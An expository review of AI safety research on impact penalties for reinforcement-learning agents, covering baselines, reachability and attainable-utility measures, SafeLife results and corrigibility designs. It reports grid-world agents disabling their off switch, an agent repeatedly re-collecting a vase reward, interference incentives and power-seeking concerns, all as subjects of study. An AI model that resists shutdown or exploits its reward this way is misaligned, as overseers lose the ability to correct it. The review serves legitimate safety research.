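Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment, which is simple to compute but ignores anything that happens after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare them at every future moment and give less weight to later ones. Let $V(s)$ be some value that depends on the state, such as 1 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken. The rollout value of $s_t$ is

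$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V\!\left(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\right)$$

and the rollout value of $s'_t$ is the same sum along the rollout from $s'_t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. In a world without chance, the agent can compute this step by step from $RV(s) = (1-\gamma)V(s) + \gamma\, RV(I(s))$, where $I(s)$ is the state that follows $s$ after a noop. (The paper prints the factor $1-\gamma$ in front of both terms, which does not agree with the sum.)

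At step 7, the vase is whole for the first two terms of the real rollout and broken afterwards, so $RV(s_t) = 1 - \gamma^2$. In the baseline it stays whole, so $RV(s'_t) = 1$. The difference is $\gamma^2$, or about 0.98 if $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent is therefore penalized for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt. If the penalty counts changes in either direction, the rescue at step 2 receives the same penalty, because the vase stays whole when it would otherwise have broken.

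These are the agent's total rewards over the 20 steps for $\beta = 1$, without discounting the rewards themselves:

| Baseline | Do nothing | Rescue the vase and stay put | Rescue the vase and put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −17 | 50 | 38 |
| Inaction | 0 | 33 | 45 |
| Stepwise, without rollouts | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 0 | 49.02 | 48.04 |

Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to put the vase back or to refrain from doing so. With rollouts, the agent receives an extra penalty for putting it back. The starting-state baseline also gives the right result here, because the vase was whole at the start and people want it to stay whole.

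One problem with rollouts is that they assume the agent stops after taking its action, so they leave out anything it plans to do next. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts a jump, where the rollout assumes it does nothing to prepare for landing. They suggest predicting what would happen if the agent kept following its current policy.

### The two grid worlds put to the test

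Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in both worlds by tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward for each action in each state and updates them from experience. They combined each of the three baselines with several deviation measures. Unreachability is how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state. Relative reachability is the loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state, averaged over all states. Attainable utility is the change in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Some versions were discounted, so a state counted as less reachable the more steps it took to get there. Undiscounted versions measured only whether the agent could get there at all.

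Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. For each combination, the experimenters tried eight penalty weights and kept the one with the best average score over the last 100 episodes. They used a hidden scoring function of the kind that *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced. The results are averages over 20 training runs with different random seeds, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour that the world was designed to reveal.

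An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, so it did little damage in either world. These worlds therefore test whether adding a penalty gives the agent a new reason to misbehave, not whether a penalty prevents damage.

On Sushi, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline because the agent took the sushi off the belt. The experimenters had chosen the best of eight weights for each penalty, so none of the others can have done appreciably better. This fits the derivation above, in which any positive weight decides the choice between two equally good routes. With either inaction baseline, every measure scored close to 1.

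Unreachability passed Sushi even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent cannot restore the starting state whatever it does. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum of 1, and a penalty that is the same for every action cannot influence the agent's choice. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called this an artefact of the grid world.

On Vase, every penalty with the starting-state or stepwise baseline performed well. With the inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability scored 0, and the agent put the vase back on the belt. Undiscounted measures that count only lost possibilities avoided this. The agent could still break the vase after rescuing it, so the rescue removed no possibilities and there was no penalty to offset. Measures that count gains as well as losses all led to offsetting, although one version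 of attainable utility avoided it some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to training that had probably not converged.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the baselines using attainable utility throughout. With the starting-state baseline, their agent stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back, and with the stepwise baseline it did neither. This supports the earlier result, although they took the vase world from Krakovna and colleagues.

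The vase world was also somewhat contrived. Krakovna told AXRP that in her first version the agent kept pushing the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. She stopped this with what she called a hack: once the vase is back on the belt, the agent can never catch up with it. By 2021 she considered the reward badly designed and was less enthusiastic about the test.

These early toy results isolate the incentives that each baseline creates, but they don't show whether the method works at a larger scale. The experiments computed reachability between all pairs of states, and *Conveyor Belt* counts 2,401 states for its small room, or about 5.8 million pairs. Krakovna and colleagues call the worlds simplistic and say that they may have overlooked other bad incentives.

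*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave. But by 2020 Krakovna and colleagues were recommending a return to the inaction baseline, because an agent should sometimes undo its own actions, for instance by closing a door it opened to go out.

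## Measuring how far two futures differ

The baseline is the state to compare with the actual one, and the deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between them as a number. The simplest measure counts the features that differ, but it gives the same score to pushing a box one square to the side as to pushing it one square into a corner, where nobody can get it out again. A designer could weight each feature, but that would bring back the long list of side effects that the comparison was meant to replace. Most proposals therefore compare what the agent could still do from each state. Breaking a vase then counts as a large change, because the agent cannot repair it, while moving a box aside counts as a small one.

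### Three measures and a hundred vases

Krakovna and colleagues start from the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs if it follows policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is the discount factor for reachability. A state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. Without discounting ($\gamma_r = 1$), $R$ is the highest probability of ever getting there. The three measures from the grid-world experiments are:

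- unreachability, $d_{UR} = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, which is high if the agent can't easily get from the actual state to the baseline state;
- relative reachability, $d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \max(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0)$, which is the average loss of reachability over all states $s$;
- attainable utility, $d_{AU} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r} |V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)|$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of auxiliary reward functions and $V_r(s)$ is the most discounted reward of kind $r$ that the agent could collect from state $s$.

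Suppose a room contains a hundred vases and nothing else that can change. The agent can break vases but not mend them, and in the baseline all of them are whole. A state specifies which vases are whole, so there are $2^{100}$ possible states. Let $\gamma_r = 1$ for the two reachability measures. For attainable utility, the designer supplies a hundred reward functions, each giving a reward of 1 per step while a particular vase is whole. With a discount factor of 0.99, the most the agent can obtain from each function is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 if its vase is whole and 0 if it is broken.

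| Measure | One vase broken | Two broken | A hundred broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Attainable utility | 1 | 2 | 100 |

When an agent breaks one vase in a room of a hundred, unreachability is already at its maximum, because the agent can't get back to a room with all hundred whole. If the task requires breaking one, the agent has no reason to spare the other 99. Relative reachability rises with each vase broken, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which that vase is whole, and those are half of the states it could reach before. But each vase adds only half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds less than 0.001.

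Attainable utility grows in proportion to the damage here only because the designer chose those hundred rewards. If the designer had supplied a single reward function that gives reward while all the vases are whole, the measure would be 100 whether one vase was broken or a hundred. With one reward function per state, which gives 1 for reaching that state, attainable utility is much the same as relative reachability, except that it also counts gains.

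A designer might instead measure how much control the agent has overall. Researchers call this empowerment and define it as how much information the agent's actions carry about the future state. Krakovna and colleagues object that an agent could replace the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase and keep as much control as before, so a penalty for lost empowerment would not apply to the loss of the sushi.

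### The box in the corner

The Box grid world, from the AI Safety Gridworlds collection, shows the weakness of unreachability. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal that adds 50 to its reward, and each move subtracts 1. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right. It can push the box back later, but it is then on the other side of the box, so it still can't restore the exact starting state. The unreachability penalty is 1 on both routes, so the agent takes the shorter one.

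Krakovna and colleagues tried each measure with all three baselines, scoring them from 0 to 1 as before. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, no better than having no penalty. The constant penalty that let it pass the Sushi test gives the agent no reason to keep the box out of the corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline, because a box in the corner rules out many more states than a box on the right.

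### Losses only, or every change

Relative reachability as defined above ignores gains in ability, whereas attainable utility penalizes both gains and losses. Whether to penalize gains is independent of the rest of the measure, since a designer can take the absolute difference in reachability or count only losses of attainable utility. Turner and colleagues argue for penalizing gains, even though people rarely mind if a robot becomes better at its job. They consider an agent that is about to be shut down.

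In one grid world, an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables the switch within the first two steps. The inaction baseline compares the future that follows from the agent's actions with the one in which it does nothing, where the switch ends the episode.

1. If the agent does nothing, it is soon off, and from then on it can achieve nothing.
2. If it disables the switch, it can do far more than in the baseline.
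3. A penalty on losses is therefore zero, and the agent disables the switch and collects its reward.
4. A penalty on all change is large, because the agent has gained nearly all its abilities relative to the baseline.

Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this. Under the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty used the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not when it used the all-change versions. The result depends on how the environment represents an interruption. It did not hold in another grid world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues.

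The all-change penalty also discourages the agent from gaining abilities for good reasons, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can hinder desirable changes more than a loss-only penalty does. The measure does not distinguish between a switch that a supervisor wants to use and a jammed door that the supervisor wants the agent to open.

### Attainable Utility Preservation

Turner and colleagues designed their method, Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP), on the assumption that designers will get the reward wrong and correct it later. A correction is useless if the agent has already wrecked equipment the agent needs to pursue the corrected goal. The designers can't tell the agent to preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal, because they haven't yet specified that goal. But breaking things tends to hinder many goals at once, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue some arbitrary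 goals may also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the discounted reward of kind $i$ that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and afterwards does its best for that reward. With $\varnothing$ for the noop, the agent receives

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Without the denominator, doubling all the auxiliary rewards would double the penalty. The denominator also makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which every auxiliary value is zero. The fraction is then 1, and the agent gets $1 - \lambda$ for finishing. So if $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the agent never finishes, whatever the auxiliary rewards are.

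Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, set $\lambda$ to 0.67, and changed one feature of the method at a time. "Yes" means the agent behaved as well as possible.

| Version | Spares the crate | Avoids the person | Leaves the off switch | Keeps the vase safe | Lets the pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Without a model to plan ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
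| Starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The version without a model disables the switch because its $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ assumes that after one noop the agent will maximize the auxiliary reward, which includes disabling the switch one step later. Disabling it now therefore makes almost no difference. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the penalty is at most 1, whereas comparing with the agent being switched off would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. The full method avoids this by using inaction rollouts.

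Relative reachability does badly in this test because Turner and colleagues gave it the inaction baseline and a loss-only penalty. They expect that it would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and the all-change penalty, so the table is evidence for those two choices, not for using random rewards instead of reachability. The two groups also got different results with the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, none of the penalties led the agent to disable the switch with that baseline. The results may differ because Krakovna and colleagues picked the best of eight weights, while Turner and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.67.

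The random rewards have a practical advantage, because as few as five were enough in the crate world, while relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states.

### One random reward in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid come alive or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones, and nothing for leaving the fragile green patterns alone. It can disturb a pattern just by walking near it. The paper noted that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large worlds that change by themselves.

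*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect observations for training an encoder, a neural network that compresses each view of the grid into one number. This number was the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to estimate how much of this reward it could attain, and 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty.

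They compared it with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. They also tried a raw penalty, which counts roughly how many cells differ from the start. The side-effect score is the distance between the final green cells and what the green cells would have been without the agent.

| Task | AUP's reward against PPO | AUP's side effects against PPO | Raw penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
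| Build patterns, easy | higher | 27.8% | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | about equal | about 75% | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns, cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

The raw penalty protected green cells well in the three worlds where nothing moves by itself, because the number of changed cells is nearly the same as the score. In the last world, which changes on its own, the agent wandered erratically under this penalty. AUP earned more reward than PPO there and caused less than half the side effects, which supports comparing abilities instead of features in worlds that change on their own.

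It is less clear why a single meaningless reward should work. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers what an agent can attain for almost any reward, so one reward can represent many. But agents did worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards than with one, the opposite of what the grid worlds had suggested. Turner and colleagues also suggest that the penalty may have sped up learning for reasons unrelated to side effects. As the penalty's final weight increased, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. Most agents were tested on the same eight levels used to train them, and results varied with the levels.

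*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ while the agent is running. It does this using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping an error rate near a chosen level. This gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, provided somebody can recognise them when they occur.

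### Whose abilities count

All these measures concern the agent's own abilities. If a robot locks a cupboard and keeps the key, it can still do everything it could do before, but its owner can't get at the plates. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count other people's prospects instead. They assume that the agent has a set of possible value functions $V$ for those who will use the world after it, with a probability $P(V)$ for each. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives an extra

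$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

The "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ sets how much others matter to the agent, and $\alpha_1$ multiplies the agent's own reward. The agent is selfish if $\alpha_2 = 0$ and works only for others if $\alpha_1 = 0$.

This formula rewards an agent for helping as well as for doing no harm. To penalize only harm, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, which is a starting-state baseline. Suppose the value for the agent's colleague is 10 at the start, 6 if the agent takes away the only key to the factory, and 13 if it returns the key and leaves some spare wood. The original formula credits the agent with 6 or 13, and the harm-only version credits it with 6 or 10. Other versions use the worst-off person's prospects or the least favourable value function. The agent receives the extra term only at the end,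 so it may prefer never to finish if it expects that term to be bad. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if every step has a negative reward and there is no discounting.

An agent needs less information about other people if it imagines itself in their place. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) takes this approach and describes such methods as likely to complement impact penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* tests empathy and an impact penalty together in a grid world where people are trapped in large vats. The agent has learned what being trapped is like by walking into vats itself. When a vat with a person inside stood away from the route to the goal, an agent with only a side-effect penalty based on random rewards rescued nobody. Adding an empathy term raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. When an empty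 vat stood in the way, an agent with only the empathy term smashed it more than 99% of the time, while an agent with both terms left it intact 99.2% of the time.

The impact penalty worked as designed here. The person is also trapped in the baseline, so leaving them there has no impact.

### An impact term in fourth place

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses attainable utility as one part of a design for corrigible agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. Nayebi gives the agent five utilities and ranks them by weight: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task.

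The agent can't observe the whole state, so the impact term compares beliefs. Let $b$ be the agent's probability distribution over states now, and $b'$ its distribution after an action and any human reply. Take $k$ auxiliary utilities, each between 0 and 1, and write $\bar u_i(b)$ for the value of the $i$-th one that the agent expects if its beliefs are $b$. The penalty is the average change in these expected values:

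$$\frac{|\bar u_1(b') - \bar u_1(b)| + \dots + |\bar u_k(b') - \bar u_k(b)|}{k}$$

Nayebi assumes that inaction leaves the world exactly as it is, so the baseline is the present. In a world that changes by itself, the agent would therefore be penalized for changes it did not cause. In a comment on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's user name), Turner mentions another problem with this baseline, which is that an agent that is running now would lose most of its abilities by letting itself be shut down. Nayebi's ranking guards against this by giving deference more weight than impact.

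The main theorem concerns a game with one round. The agent can act at once and bypass the off switch, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the agent off. Waiting earns +1 for deference and the other two earn −1. Let $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ be the weights, and let task utility lie between $-B$ and $B$. One of the conditions is equivalent to

$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$$

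The left side is what the agent loses by not waiting, and the right side is the most it could gain in truthfulness, low impact and task success combined. Given similar conditions on the other weights, Nayebi proves that an agent following any optimal policy waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and keeps the impact penalty at zero, and only then pursues the task. If the agent learns its utilities with some error, the probability of failure is at most proportional to that error.

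A further theorem extends this to many rounds, but only under the very restrictive assumption that a safety margin for each of three properties exceeds $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$. The margin for low impact is at most $\alpha_4$. Since $\alpha_4$ is the smallest of the first four weights, $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$. So $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ must be below 1/8, and $\gamma$ below 1/9. An agent with such a discount factor gives little weight to anything beyond the next step, whereas the agents in Turner and colleagues' grid worlds used 0.996.

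The impact term also has a smaller role in Nayebi's approach than in AUP. Turner and colleagues relied on it to keep the agent from interfering with the off switch. Nayebi uses separate utilities for that, which require someone to specify or learn what counts as deference and as a working switch.

### Pedestrians, pigeons and cats

These measures are appealing partly because designers seem able to use them without describing human values. Armstrong questions this in the discussion of Krakovna's post. Discussing an example involving a car, he writes that a pedestrian going from alive to dead is bad, while a pigeon going from the road into the air is fine, so the measure needs to represent what things mean. Krakovna replies that hitting a pedestrian has a larger effect than startling a pigeon because it removes more options, and that both relative reachability and attainable utility reflect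 this.

Koen Holtman then makes the case harder by asking about a vehicle that must drive over one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have definite views about how these compare, and he doubts that anyone could reproduce those views by tuning constants in a formula about lost options.

The room of vases supports his doubt. Suppose three of the vases are replaced by a pigeon, a cat and a pedestrian, each either alive or dead. Killing any one of them makes half of all states unreachable, so relative reachability is 1/2 in each case. The pedestrian counts for more only if the model also includes what the pedestrian would have done later, or if someone gives more weight to the states in which the pedestrian is alive.

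Krakovna agrees that designers probably can't avoid such information altogether. She hopes agents can learn much of it without human labels, for instance by observing how people have arranged the world, and that designers can put it into the weights. Holtman answers that this still brings in human values indirectly. Even a rule to keep the world close to its present state relies on everything people have already done to it.

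Turner separates two purposes of an impact measure. One is to stop a very capable agent from seizing power, and he thinks a clean solution to this, if there is one, will not need to represent human values. The other is to prevent ordinary side effects, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He thinks AUP can also prevent many of these, but not all. Some effects are bad only because of what people value, and others are too remote to affect the agent's abilities, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet.

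Turner gives priority to preventing power-seeking, because he thinks the second purpose can't be achieved with a superhuman agent otherwise. Holtman doubts that even power-seeking can be prevented without a richer model. In his view, it becomes catastrophic when at least two parties with different goals share a world, so a theory of power-seeking has to represent all of them. Turner thinks it should be enough for the agent not to gain much power for itself.

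## Whole courses of action: delayed effects, self-restriction and subagents

Whether an action does damage often depends on what the agent does next. Opening a door is harmless if the agent closes it again. A penalty that compares one action at a time with a noop can therefore seem right for each action and still lead the agent to choose the wrong plan.

### An open door and a red light

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to go from a house to a store. The door is shut at first, and there is a vase in the house. The agent opens the door and steps outside. The vase is still intact, but if the door stays open, the wind will knock the vase over and break it. The agent can prevent this by closing the door before going on to the store.

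Suppose the agent uses the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts, which predict what will happen if it takes no further action. Let a state be worth 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. The discount factor is 0.99 and the penalty weight is 1.

1. The agent opens the door. In the rollout from the real state, the vase is whole for one step and broken ever after, so the rollout is worth 0.01. If the agent had done nothing, it would still be indoors with the door shut, and the rollout would be worth 1. The agent pays 0.99.
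2. Once outside, the agent can leave the door open, and the vase breaks. It would also have broken if the agent had stood still, so the agent pays nothing.
3. If the agent closes the door instead, the vase survives, although it would have broken if the agent had stood still. A penalty on losses alone is again zero, but a penalty on all change is 1.

The agent is penalized for a broken vase when it opens the door, even if the vase never breaks. After that, a penalty on losses gives it no reason to close the door, and a penalty on all change gives it a reason to leave it open. The inaction baseline is a world in which the door never opened, so under it the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step at which the vase is broken and no penalty if it closes the door in time.

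Krakovna's post on the choice of baseline gives a version with higher stakes, in which a car has to drive along a straight road from A to B and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light on the way.

1. The car is standing at A. The agent accelerates, and from then on the car travels at a constant speed unless the agent does something. The rollout predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian, so the agent pays for the collision as it pulls away, even if it is going to brake.
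2. Just before the light, a noop carries the car through it and into the pedestrian. Since the collision is now the default, the agent pays nothing for driving on.
3. If the agent stops and then accelerates again, it departs from the default twice. Krakovna expects that it would have to pay for stopping.

With the inaction baseline, the car is still parked at A and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent avoids a penalty by stopping.

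One possible fix for the stepwise baseline is to count saving the vase as a negative penalty, but this would also encourage interference. Closing the door would give the agent a reward of 1, which would make up for the earlier penalty of 0.99. The agent would get the same reward for saving things it had never endangered, so it would have a reason to take the sushi off the belt before the hungry person could eat it. A baseline of inaction is supposed to prevent this kind of interference.

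### Which effects to undo

Closing the door and putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt are both cases of offsetting, in which the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. Vika argues that offsetting is desirable if the effect is not part of the task, and undesirable if the effect is the purpose of the task. By this standard, the agent should close the door, since opening it was only a means of getting to the store, but should not put the vase back, since the task was to save it.

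The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all offsetting, including offsetting that prevents delayed damage. The inaction baseline preserves the incentive to prevent that damage, but also the incentive to destroy the result of the task. The starting-state baseline avoids this trade-off, but it makes the agent interfere with changes it did not cause.

Krakovna proposes combining the inaction baseline with the remedy already described for the belt world, a task reward that the agent earns for as long as the task stays done. She concedes that designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, but she thinks it is reasonable to expect them to say which effects belong to the task, because that is part of saying what the agent should do. The agent on its way to the store would lose no reward by closing the door, because its reward depends only on reaching the store.

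Some tasks don't allow such a reward. If the agent receives rewards only occasionally, and only for real achievements, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline at each one. In the belt world, the agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt at step 2. The baseline restarts at that moment, with the vase safely on the floor, and continues with noops. If the agent leaves the vase there, the actual world matches the baseline and the agent keeps the full 50. If it puts the vase back, the vase is broken for the last 12 of the 20 steps, and with a penalty weight of 1 the agent gets 38. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, it got 33 for leaving the vase on the floor and 45 for putting it back.

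The designer still needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the task. Otherwise the agent could drop a vase from a tower just before collecting a reward, and the new baseline would start with the vase already falling. With a rollout at step 2, the agent on the belt also receives a penalty of about 0.98 for the rescue itself if the measure counts gains.

A technical drawback of returning to the inaction baseline is that the agent also has to know how much time has passed to compute its penalty. With the stepwise baseline, the previous state and its last action are enough. Under the inaction baseline, a vase lying beside the belt brings no penalty at step 3, when the baseline vase is still whole, but it does at step 4, when the baseline vase has broken, even though the room looks the same at both steps. The penalty therefore lacks the Markov property, on which standard reinforcement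 learning relies.

Krakovna offers two fixes. One is to use a single state, drawn at random from the inaction rollout, as the baseline. But a state from late in the rollout may contain changes that have not happened yet, and a measure that counts every difference would then give the agent a reason to make them happen sooner.

The other repair is to compute one penalty at the beginning, by comparing a prediction of the agent's whole course of action with the inaction rollout. A commenter objected that such a penalty depends on the agent's entire policy, which seems to make learning harder. Krakovna replied that the designer can pick a random number $N$, simulate the agent's policy and inaction for $N$ steps each, and compare the two final states. This requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout needs only a model of what happens after a noop.

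### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Krakovna and colleagues also try to derive a penalty from a simple premise instead of choosing one because it works. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks a vase on the way to its goal, it can't later put flowers in the vase. They therefore treat the current task as the first of two, and reward the agent for being able to do the second, which is still unknown.

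Let each possible future task $i$ consist in reaching some goal state $g_i$, for a reward of 1. Let $N_i(s)$ be the number of steps that the best policy needs to get there from state $s$, so that the task is worth $V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N_i(s)}]$. After $T$ steps the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

$$r_{aux}(s_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s_T)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the future task is task $i$, and Krakovna and colleagues make all states equally likely as goals. $D(s_T)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s_T$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. They interpret the discount factor $\gamma$ as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so $1-\gamma$ is the probability that the future task begins now.

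The designer has to define the range of possible tasks instead of defining side effects. If the only task in that range is restoring the starting state, the formula becomes an ordinary reward for avoiding irreversible actions. Krakovna and colleagues expect that including simple tasks will also preserve the agent's ability to do more complicated ones. For example, an agent that keeps two vases whole because each might be needed for a separate task can also do a task that needs both.

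#### A definition of interference

This reward causes trouble in a world that changes by itself. A person who eats lunch removes every future task that involves the food, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues turn this into a formal test. They set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that the agent has no legitimate reason to do anything. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the discounted auxiliary reward that the agent can then expect if it starts in $s_0$ and follows policy $\pi$:

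$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{aux}(s_k)\right]$$

Let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The agent has an interference incentive if some policy $\pi$ has $W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$, meaning that it could collect more auxiliary reward by departing from the baseline, even though it has no task to do.

Their smallest example has two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$, which can be read as a dish waiting on the table and the dish eaten. By default the world moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ after one step and stays there, but the agent can keep the world in $x_0$ indefinitely. Each state has one possible future task. The agent can never get back to $x_0$ from $x_1$, but it can reach $x_1$ from $x_0$ in one step by letting the person eat.

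Both options earn the same reward at the start. After that, following the default earns $\gamma\beta F(1)$, and holding the dish back earns $\gamma\beta\,(F(0) + \gamma F(1))$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both tasks equally likely, these are about 0.495β and 0.985β. The agent interferes whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. To make it leave lunch alone, the designer would have to consider the second task at least a hundred times as likely as the first.

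#### The baseline policy as a filter

Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by ignoring future tasks that would have become impossible anyway. They run the baseline policy from the start for as many steps as the real agent has taken, which leads to the baseline state $s'_T$. Then they imagine two agents setting out for the same goal $g_i$, one from the real state and one from the baseline state. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the real agent gets its reward only when both are there. Let $n$ be the number of steps that the real agent needs and $n'$ the number that the baseline agent needs. The future task is then worth

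$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}\right]$$

In the lunch example, the baseline agent can never reach the uneaten dish, so the real agent earns nothing for being able to reach it. Holding the dish back now earns 0.490β, less than the 0.495β earned by following the default.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that no policy collects more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy in any deterministic environment. In such an environment, the future task is worth $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, which is never more than $\gamma^{n'}$. An agent that follows the baseline policy has $n = n'$ and gets $\gamma^{n'}$. The baseline policy therefore does at least as well as any other policy at every step and for every future task, whatever probabilities the designer gives to the tasks.

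The result is closely related to relative reachability, which measures the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. In a deterministic environment, $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$ is the smaller of $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n'}$. The loss of reachability is $\max(0,\, \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n)$, which equals $\gamma^{n'}$ minus the smaller one. With the inaction baseline, $\gamma^{n'}$ does not depend on the agent's actions, so rewarding the ability and penalizing its loss create the same incentives. The paper thus gives a justification for the version of this existing measure that counts only losses.

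It probably also has that version's weakness. In the earlier grid-world experiments, a loss-only penalty with the inaction baseline let the agent disable its off switch. Disabling the switch in order to finish a task does not count as interference, because the definition covers only what the agent would do without a task.

The proof also depends on the environment being deterministic. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent standing idle in a room. A person walks in, with a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person knocks over the vase, and it should not break the vase itself if the person doesn't.

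Suppose the designer simulates the baseline separately, with fresh random draws, and the future task requires a whole vase. If the agent does nothing, the vase is whole in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent protects the vase from the person, the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent has a reason to interfere. This incentive disappears if the person does the same thing in both worlds, because the probability is then 0.9 whether or not the agent interferes.

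Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose refining the definition so that the baseline policy is optimal for each fixed outcome of the random events. In a simulator, the designer can do this by using the same random seed twice. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator. The same difficulty arises with the draught that may or may not have toppled the vase, since the designer has to know how the random events turned out.

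#### Coins, boxes and a neural network

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. In this version of Sushi, the agent has to make a detour to take the dish off the belt. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path. Box is the same as before. The other two worlds adapt the puzzle game Sokoban. One has two coins and two boxes, and the other has three of each. The agent has to collect the coins, and it can save time by pushing the boxes against walls, where it can't move them away again. Each coin vanishes when the agent collects it, so the task itself is irreversible.

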